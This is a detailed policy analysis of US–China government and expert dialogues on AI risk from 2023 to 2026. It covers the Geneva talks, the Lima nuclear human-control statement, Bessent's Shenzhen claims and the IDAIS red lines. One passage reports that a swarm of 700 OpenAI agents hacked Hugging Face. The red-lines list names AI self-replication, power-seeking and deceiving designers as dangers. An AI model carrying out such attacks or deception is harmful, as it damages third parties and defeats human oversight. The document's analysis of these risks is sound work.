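The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance in AI that the United States must win. It does not propose talks with Beijing, and its section on diplomacy is mostly about allies. The plan calls on agencies to export American AI systems to friendly countries, enforce chip controls more strictly, and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. It also proposes exploring features that would reveal a chip's location, so that officials could check whether it had ended up in a country of concern.

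But the plan also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models for these risks. The administration took seriously some of the risks that Biden's officials had raised in Geneva, and intended to deal with them at home and with allies. The plan is therefore good evidence that Washington was not seeking a second round in 2025. It does little to show that the plan itself ended the dialogue, because 14 months had already passed since Geneva without one.

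The two governments kept talking during this period, and their trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October 2025. They discussed AI only indirectly, through the chips it runs on. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, chip export controls and restrictions on computing power remained the real focus of AI negotiations for most of the year before May 2026.

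### Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump returned to office. The main result was a truce in the trade war. China suspended new export controls on rare earths, and the United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

AI came up, but the two governments agreed to nothing about its risks. In the Chinese readout, Xi said that the countries had good prospects for cooperation on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and that the relevant departments should talk more. The White House fact sheet covered fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and tariffs but did not mention AI cooperation. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips and that China would be talking to the American chip designer Nvidia. He said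 they had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

Neither government's account mentions AI safety, a second round of the Geneva talks or the nuclear statement from Lima. Xi's remark resembles what he said at Woodside, where he also listed AI among promising areas. But at Woodside the Americans turned the subject into an agreement to hold talks, and in Busan apparently nobody did. The American omission doesn't establish a refusal, since a fact sheet about a trade deal might leave out a minor exchange, but it does suggest that Trump was not looking to announce progress on AI risk.

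### Mismatched delegations

There are several explanations for the two-year gap, and more than one may be true. One is that the two governments sent the wrong people to Geneva. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Geopolitechs heard similar complaints from the American side that China had sent mostly diplomats and policy generalists who did not engage with the risks of frontier AI.

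Asia Society disagrees about the Americans. It says that both governments staffed the channel with generalists, that neither had an institution combining technical knowledge of frontier models with authority over them, and that the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise. The published lists of participants are not enough to tell whether this is right, because they name only agencies and the most senior people. They show that China sent its foreign ministry and several bodies that regulate or promote AI. The new US AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department, but it is unclear from the readout whether anyone from the institute took part.

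The head of China's delegation was responsible for relations with the United States, not for arms control or technology. Asia Society notes that neither country put its arms control officials in charge. Beijing's choice is consistent with it seeing the meeting as part of the overall relationship, in which complaints about chips would naturally come up.

The bad first meeting does not fully explain why there was no second. The two governments could have corrected the mismatch between their delegations by sending different people, and they agreed in August 2024 to meet again, knowing who had come to Geneva.

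### Export controls

The argument that export controls prevented a second round rests on China's repeated complaints. Xi objected to the controls at Woodside, his officials objected in Geneva, and in August 2024 Wang urged Sullivan to end what he called the suppression of China in trade, science and technology. According to Singer, the United States in 2024 rejected any "chips for safety" deal, which would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. If Beijing came to Geneva mainly to get chips, it had little reason to meet again.

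The United States also expanded its export controls. In late May 2024, ICAS (2024), a Washington research institute that studies US–China relations, predicted that the controls would be much broader by year's end, despite the cordial tone in Geneva. On 2 December, about two weeks after Lima, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports of several critical minerals to the United States.

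The timing also counts against a strict version of this explanation. China agreed to Woodside, Geneva, a second round and the Lima statement while the controls were in place. Beijing used the talks to protest against the controls but did not make their removal a condition for talking in any published text. It may have done so privately after August 2024, or the new restrictions in December may have ended whatever interest remained, but neither government has published evidence of either.

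### The suspicion of a trap

Export controls also matter because they suggest that the United States wants to hold China back. A government that believes this will be wary when its rival proposes limits on a technology in the name of safety. Sullivan told The Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative involving restrictions as a trap.

Sullivan has an interest in explaining why his own policy achieved little, but there is Chinese testimony too. According to the Geopolitechs article, whose author has taken part in Track II meetings, some Chinese observers think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when its technological lead is small, and prefers pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. Others ask why the United States does not strengthen its own rules first if it is so worried.

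Chinese experts also have more practical objections. They fear that joint testing of models could let American intelligence learn about Chinese companies and government data. They worry that a bilateral arrangement would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries at the UN. They also doubt that an American president's promise will outlast his presidency, and the Geneva talks give them reason to, because the next administration let the dialogue lapse.

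The distrust is mutual. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, told The Times that China's lag in AI was not a strategic choice, and he doubts its claims to be uninterested in the most advanced AI. The newspaper describes a worry in Washington that Beijing will cite its lag to win concessions. In hindsight, American officials believe that American companies lost out after China joined the World Trade Organization and after the Obama administration's agreement with Beijing on cyber theft.

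In the race dilemma, such suspicion makes a government less willing to hold back, but not obviously unwilling to talk. A government that suspects a trap can attend, listen and refuse to sign, which is close to what China did in Geneva.

### Low priority

Perhaps neither government cared enough to arrange another meeting. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted a channel for emergencies involving AI. He says they authorised the talks but felt considerably less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. The phrase "at an appropriate time" is consistent with his account.

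Chinese policy helps explain the difference. In 2024 Beijing was mainly encouraging companies to use AI in manufacturing and other industries, while American laboratories were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. The risk of losing control of a system far more capable than any in use would have seemed remote to officials whose main concerns were factories, content rules and access to chips. Some people in Washington think this was a pose. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Times that Americans find it hard to believe China isn't pursuing general intelligence too, though the newspaper reported that most insiders believe Beijing's stated strategy is sincere.

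Low priority on the American side better explains the lack of a second round in 2025 than in 2024. Sullivan raised AI with both Wang and Xi in the last months of Biden's term, but the new administration saw the stakes differently. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

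China's lack of urgency and America's preference for racing have both kept the two governments from setting a date for a second round. But in January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for a revival of the official dialogue, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. AI Safety in China, which collected these remarks, notes that such views do not represent official policy.

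### What the restart supports and weakens

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The agreement provides a rough test of the explanations for the two-year gap, because any supposed obstacle that was still there at the time cannot have been enough by itself to prevent the two sides from agreeing to talk.

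Export controls were still in place when the two sides met. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that they had not discussed chip controls, as reported in Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing would not discuss AI risk until Washington gave way on chips. A weaker version of the idea is still plausible, because the pressure on China had eased a little in December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which was more powerful than any it could legally sell there before. Export controls may also limit what the talks can produce, even if they don't prevent the talks from happening.

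Chinese suspicion hadn't gone away either. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the summit that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Beijing still agreed to a dialogue, at a time when many in Washington thought China was only months behind in AI. According to the sceptics, that is exactly when America proposes guardrails in bad faith.

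The restart also came before either government had solved its staffing problem. Asia Society judged that conditions for including technical experts had become somewhat more favourable, but that neither country yet had an institution with both the knowledge and the authority to make the dialogue work. Mismatched delegations therefore better explain why Geneva produced so little than why two years passed without a second round.

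Trump's return very probably lengthened the gap, since his team declined to continue the dialogue that Biden's had handed over. But he agreed to talks 16 months later, with the Action Plan still in place, so talks were evidently possible under a Republican administration committed to winning the AI race.

The biggest change was a greater sense of urgency. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it alarmed officials in both capitals. Sullivan said that the Trump team's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks", and that China's urgency had increased as well. The Americans also wanted to discuss a narrower subject than in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate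 to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Terrorists and criminals threaten both countries, and the two governments can discuss that threat without accepting that their own companies might lose control of an AI system.

The restart therefore best supports the explanation that the talks had been a low priority, though it is only one case and other things had also changed. The trade truce had held since Busan, and Bessent, who led the trade negotiations, already had a working channel to Beijing. Chinese research on AI safety had also advanced. Singer mentions that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder thought the results were similar to his company's.

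The delay during Biden's last eight months in office is harder to explain. His administration wanted a second round, so American indifference can't be the reason. China had agreed to one but did not hurry, with an American election and new export controls approaching. The Chinese government has not said whether it was waiting for a better offer, the next president or a reason to care.

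## What have the two sides agreed about nuclear weapons and military AI?

On 11 November 2023, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Their article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two unnamed sources. They expected the announcement when the presidents met at Woodside four days later.

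The presidents met on the Wednesday and announced no ban. They agreed to hold government talks on AI, and neither the White House nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned AI in any kind of weapon. The prediction was for a specific event on a specific date, so it clearly failed, but it can't be given a Brier score because it had no probability attached.

Other predictions that week were more accurate. On 14 November, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) predicted roughly what happened. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, Bishop (2023) wrote that he would be "shocked" by a pledge and had heard there might be a working group instead. According to Semafor, he added that Beijing wanted to use such a group to complain about technology controls, which it did in Geneva six months later.

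There were good reasons at the time to doubt that the two countries would agree to limit military AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) found no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction, and noted that US law arguably stops a president from making one without Congress. A 1961 arms control act requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that both countries had used autonomous drones for some time and were unlikely to give them up just because AI now powered some of them. He thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more likely.

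The newspaper's sources may have mistaken a proposal for a settled deal. If the two sides were already negotiating the nuclear statement at Woodside, as Sullivan's account implies, the report was right about one of its two subjects but wrong about the date, and "ban" was too strong a word for what the presidents eventually agreed.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi made the statement at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They issued no joint text, but each government published its own readout. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces both in English.

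| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Military AI in general | They stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |
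| AI in general | They affirmed the need to address AI's risks, improve safety and international cooperation, and promote "AI for good for all" | They affirmed the need for more international cooperation and for "AI for good and for all" |

The two governments' sentences on nuclear weapons differ only in their first verb, so their accounts of what the presidents agreed do not conflict. This makes the Lima statement a bilateral political commitment, and a better established one than most of what the two governments have said to each other about AI. Neither sentence contains the word "AI", but both governments placed theirs in a paragraph about AI.

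As at Woodside, the rest of the Chinese paragraph omits the language on AI risk and safety that appears in the US one. It also omits the sentence on military AI. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had suggested a possible reason a year earlier, telling Breaking Defense that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged and without objective meaning. China had, however, endorsed a text on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023.

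### What each government had said before

The principle was not new for the United States. In 2022 it had promised, with Britain and France, to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of the same year contains a similar promise to keep a human "in the loop". A later president could change these policies. A 2023 bill to deny funds for launches by autonomous systems did not pass. In December 2024, five weeks after Lima, Congress adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear order.

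China had said less about AI in nuclear command. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in a December 2021 position paper it asked states to keep weapon systems under human control. But according to Breaking Defense, China considers a weapon autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. China can therefore support a ban on such weapons while keeping nearly every system an army might want.

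In February 2023 the State Department included the longer formula of the United States, Britain and France in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to endorse, but it removed the formula before November. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, said many governments had welcomed the passage, but the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion and the department did not want it to become an obstacle. The formula reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, the text on military AI that China declined to endorse in Seoul in September 2024. Two months later Xi accepted the much shorter Lima sentence.

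At a briefing in Lima, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and, when pressed, said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

No public record explains why the statement took a year, but the summit calendar, mistrust and worsening relations over nuclear weapons probably all contributed. Presidents usually save joint statements for their meetings, and Biden and Xi did not meet between Woodside and Lima. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Semafor that American diplomats felt they had "gotten burned" when they approached China about military AI, because the Chinese did not seem to engage seriously. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with Washington in protest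 at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The wording may have avoided some of these obstacles. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from "nuclear risk reduction", which means avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. China has always objected to arms control talks that would treat its smaller arsenal like the American one. The statement was presented as an AI issue and concerned who decides to use nuclear weapons, so it did not raise the question of arsenal size.

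### A warning and a few minutes

Suppose an American satellite detects heat that may come from missile launches in China. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. Officers need some of that time to confirm the warning and reach the president, who may have fewer than ten minutes left to decide. An AI system has already sorted the satellite data and discarded what it classified as noise. It reports an attack, and the president orders a launch in return.

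China could face the same situation. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building early-warning satellites and radars that would let it fire back before incoming missiles land.

The president in this example has kept to the Lima statement, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons. Whether the president had any real control depends on how accurate the warning was. Suppose the AI system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of a real attack on a tense day is one in 10,000. Over ten million such days, the system would catch 990 of 1,000 real attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. A president who took "99% reliable" to mean a 99% chance of an attack would overestimate that chance elevenfold.

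A second warning system with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 99%. But if the AI combined the data from both systems before anyone saw them, and a single software fault could corrupt the result, the president would see the same message and could not tell whether the chance was 9% or 99%.

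Something similar happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, without AI. A new satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov's job was to assess warnings before they reached the people with authority to launch, which he did not have. The American or Chinese government could replace an officer like him with software without breaking the Lima statement, as long as its leader still made the final decision.

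The longer formula that the United States shares with Britain and France would keep a human in Petrov's job, because judging a warning is critical to "informing" the decision. The table applies both formulas to the steps in the example.

| Step | Lima statement | US–British–French formula |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides which sensor readings officers see | Allowed without a human | A human must be involved |
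| AI estimates whether an attack is under way | Allowed without a human | A human must be involved |
| AI recommends a response | Allowed without a human | A human must be involved |
| Someone decides to launch | Must be a human | Must be a human |
| Software transmits the order | Allowed without a human | A human must be involved |

Even the longer formula would not settle how much human involvement is enough, since an officer with 20 seconds to click "confirm" would count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that without clear rules on which decisions stay with people, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war.

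The Lima sentence has other gaps. A leader could order a system in advance to launch if an attack destroyed the capital, as Soviet planners considered, and argue that a human had made the decision. The sentence also doesn't apply to conventional weapons, even when they threaten nuclear ones. If an autonomous drone sank a submarine that carried nuclear missiles, the other side might treat that as the start of a nuclear war.

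### Is a promise that costs nothing worth having?

Some people think the Lima statement has little value because it was easy to make. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had said a year earlier that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anybody handing nuclear weapons over to AI, so the statement may not have required either government to give anything up.

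Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but to find out how much a command system relies on AI, they would need access to its software and procedures, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. A government that secretly meant to automate its launch decisions would lose nothing by making the same promise.

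The calculation from the race dilemma shows why that matters. Suppose Washington thinks it 60% likely that China will always keep a human in control. If China would make the promise just as readily while planning to automate, Washington learns nothing from it, and the figure stays at 60%. If China would be only half as likely to make the promise in that case, the figure rises to 75% (0.6 divided by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). The statement is therefore evidence only if a government with other plans would have been more reluctant to make it.

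The statement's history suggests that the subject was at least somewhat awkward. Jenkins's department dropped the nuclear passage from its own declaration because it might have put governments off, and China took a year to agree to one sentence. These difficulties are weak evidence about intentions, because governments hesitated over the longer, more restrictive wording, and Beijing may have disliked American authorship more than the restriction. China's agreement to the short sentence should improve Washington's view of China's intentions a little at most.

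Sullivan defended the statement on different grounds. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and a basic principle was a good place. He was less worried that a machine would soon launch missiles than that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He saw the statement as a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety.

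This defence works only if further steps follow. Sullivan avoided predicting that they would, saying they would be up to Beijing. When a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." The official AI talks had already lapsed by then, and when Trump and Xi met in Busan a year later, neither government's account of the meeting mentioned the statement. By Sullivan's standard, the statement achieved little in its first two years.

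A better argument is that the lack of verification matters less here than it would for limits on frontier AI. A government that secretly trains a more powerful model may gain a lead over its rival, so it has a reason to cheat. Letting software decide on a nuclear launch gains a government very little in normal times and risks starting a war by accident, so each side has its own reason to keep the promise, whatever the other does. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. It might see automation as a way to guarantee retaliation, and a one-sentence promise would do little to stop it.

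Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that supports binding law, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that guidelines and political declarations are not enough, and that most states agree. James Lewis of CSIS thought binding law was "not in the cards" but that countries could still make progress on norms. Events so far support Lewis's view of binding law. A shared norm may still be useful if, for example, an official who proposes to automate part of the launch decision has to explain why the country should depart from what its president affirmed.

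### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two years after Lima. The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. He called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for it.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length. He described the agreement in three ways, which don't mean the same thing:

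- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first applies to every military decision, down to a drone's choice of target. The second applies only to "major" actions but seems to cover them from start to finish. The third applies only to the moment somebody launches an operation. Almost any army already meets it, because its commanders order operations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is stricter than the third in some respects.

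Bessent reported that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for armed forces. Xinhua's account, as Global Times carried it, does not mention an agreement on military AI, only Xi's general call for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, printed Bessent's words next to a Xinhua sentence similar to the one in Global Times.

Xi's wording was not new either, nor was it specific to the United States. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, already included the demand that AI always remain under human control.

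Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports joint decisions from the same meeting, including an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". It mentions no similar agreement on military AI, which counts somewhat against Bessent's account. Xinhua may have left out a point that both presidents accepted in conversation, perhaps because Xi did not want it published. Alternatively, Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a commitment.

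Trump's comments do not settle what the two sides have agreed. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he told journalists on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards for super intelligence, but he seems to have been describing something still to be done. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

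Neither government appears to have published a text of the agreement since the summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted on 20 November that Washington had not yet released its own account of the meeting, and no White House fact sheet seems to have followed by early December. VOA reported the week after the summit that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

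In Shenzhen, the two presidents endorsed one text on nuclear weapons, a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. They repeated the January 2022 principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised three-way talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Global Times summary of the declaration does not mention AI or human control.

Bessent's account of Shenzhen also covers conventional forces, which Lima does not. But Lima is documented in nearly identical sentences from both governments, while the source for Shenzhen is a television interview with Bessent, who was not responsible for the armed forces. A forecasting question about a US–China commitment on military AI could resolve yes for nuclear weapons based on Lima, but Shenzhen could count only if the criteria allow a commitment reported by only one side.

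Even a signed text in Bessent's narrowest wording would fall well short of the drone ban that the South China Morning Post predicted in 2023, because a commander could still approve an operation and let the drones choose their own targets.

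## What did the unofficial dialogues contribute?

Months before Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a group of American and Chinese experts announced that they had agreed on the same principle. They belonged to a Track II dialogue that Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had run since 2019. Some participants believe their work helped bring about the Lima statement. If they are right, forecasters should closely watch agreements between experts as a possible early sign of agreements between governments.

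### Five meetings of scientists

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

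The table is based on the organisers' summaries in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and the signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. It also uses two accounts of the London meeting, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). All four founders signed all five statements.

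| Meeting | Some of the other signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
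| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Treating AI safety as a global public good, with emergency agreements between states |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton; Fu; Wei Kai of a research academy under China's industry ministry | Mandatory safety tests, and red lines that an international body can verify |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Other AI researchers and governance experts | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

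### The Beijing red lines

The scientists made their most specific demands in Beijing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they proposed five limits:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
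- No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

They also asked governments to register the largest models and training runs.

About two dozen people signed, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed, although American companies were the most likely to reach the red lines first.

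On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. Two months later, Chinese officials met the Americans in Geneva and reportedly dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. They may not have been the same officials, but the delegation does not seem to have shared the earlier enthusiasm.

No government appears to have banned building systems that cross any of the five lines. The closest match is the ministers' statement from Seoul, which lists several of the same dangers but forbids nothing, and China did not sign it. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which is roughly the kind of attack the fourth line was meant to rule out.

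Governments have done more about registration and reporting, but mostly not because of the scientists. In China, most new public-facing models must be registered and tested before release. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that these rules are generally aimed at political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders and psychological dependence on chatbots. In the United States, an October 2023 order from Biden, five months before the Beijing meeting, required companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. This is similar to the incident reporting the scientists asked for in Venice.

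There is better evidence of influence inside China. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, called on states to encourage AI safety institutes, and five months later Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this counterpart to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s, and to the role of senior Chinese figures in international forums. But those forums included the official Bletchley summit, and Britain and the United States already had institutes that China could copy.

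Xi has also adopted some of the scientists' language. At a 2026 forum he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI. He did not name anything that an AI system should never do.

### Memos, war games and a glossary

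The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a smaller series that focuses on AI in national security. Participants recount its origins in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, worried that the two countries would build up their military AI without understanding each other's intentions. Brookings approached Fu Ying, who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. The two teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

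The teams published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, and met in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful things they did. The memos made it harder for Americans to believe that the Chinese don't understand the ways AI can go wrong. Americans who believe this have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves, because they expect their rival to do the same.

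Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, deliberately leaving out whether the system was American or Chinese. This let the teams discuss a shared danger without defending their own governments. Later, Americans and Chinese played war games in mixed teams. Schneider said the games also showed where the two sides disagreed or misread each other.

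In August 2024 the teams published a glossary of AI terms. They compared definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than inventing compromises. This is useful for terms such as "autonomous weapon", which China defines very narrowly.

On 5 April 2024 the organisers published the two teams' points of agreement in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the law of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

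Xiao Qian, who has taken part on the Tsinghua side from the start, believes the dialogue achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. She admits geopolitical tension limited its progress, and that new sanctions sometimes made the talks harder.

### Company staff in Geneva, and newer meetings

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings.

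ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the Geneva talks. Chinese companies did sign the Beijing red lines, but leading American ones did not. Participants in Geneva told the newspaper they had discussed the risks of AI and investment in safety research. They do not seem to have published a joint statement, so outsiders can't compare what they agreed with what governments did later.

A newer series does publish its results. Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026 to help safety research keep pace with the technology, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports the results. The participants included people from Huawei and Fudan University, and the steering committee included Meserole and founders of IDAIS. A government organised the exchange, so it is closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue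 on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four dialogues that the centre held with European experts in 2024 and 2025.

### Did the experts prepare the way for Lima?

The Lima statement is the best case for the claim that Track II talks lead to official agreements, because it is the clearest commitment on AI that the two governments have made and the experts had endorsed its principle first. The main events were:

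1. In October 2019 the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began. Schneider recalls that her first scenarios already included AI and the use of nuclear weapons.
2. By the end of 2022 each government had separately published a principle of human control over weapons.
3. In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside but did not make the pledge on nuclear weapons that the South China Morning Post had expected.
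4. In April 2024 Brookings announced that its experts and Tsinghua's shared the principle of human control.
5. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima.

Jake Sullivan has said that the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate. If so, officials were already working on it at least five months before Brookings announced the experts' agreement, so the announcement can't have given them the idea, even though it came before the statement. Private briefings might have. Brookings has not said when the two teams first agreed, which could have been years before the announcement.

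No participant's published account names anyone who both took part in the dialogue and negotiated the Lima statement. But some participants had good connections in government. Colin Kahl, who led the dialogue's American team by the time of Lima, had been the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023. His office oversaw the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which contains a version of the same principle. The idea may therefore have passed from the government to the experts rather than the reverse.

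The participants all have an interest in the dialogue looking successful, but they differ in how much credit they claim. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. Kahl said only that the experts had agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, traced the agreement to the glossary, but the glossary came out only three months before Lima.

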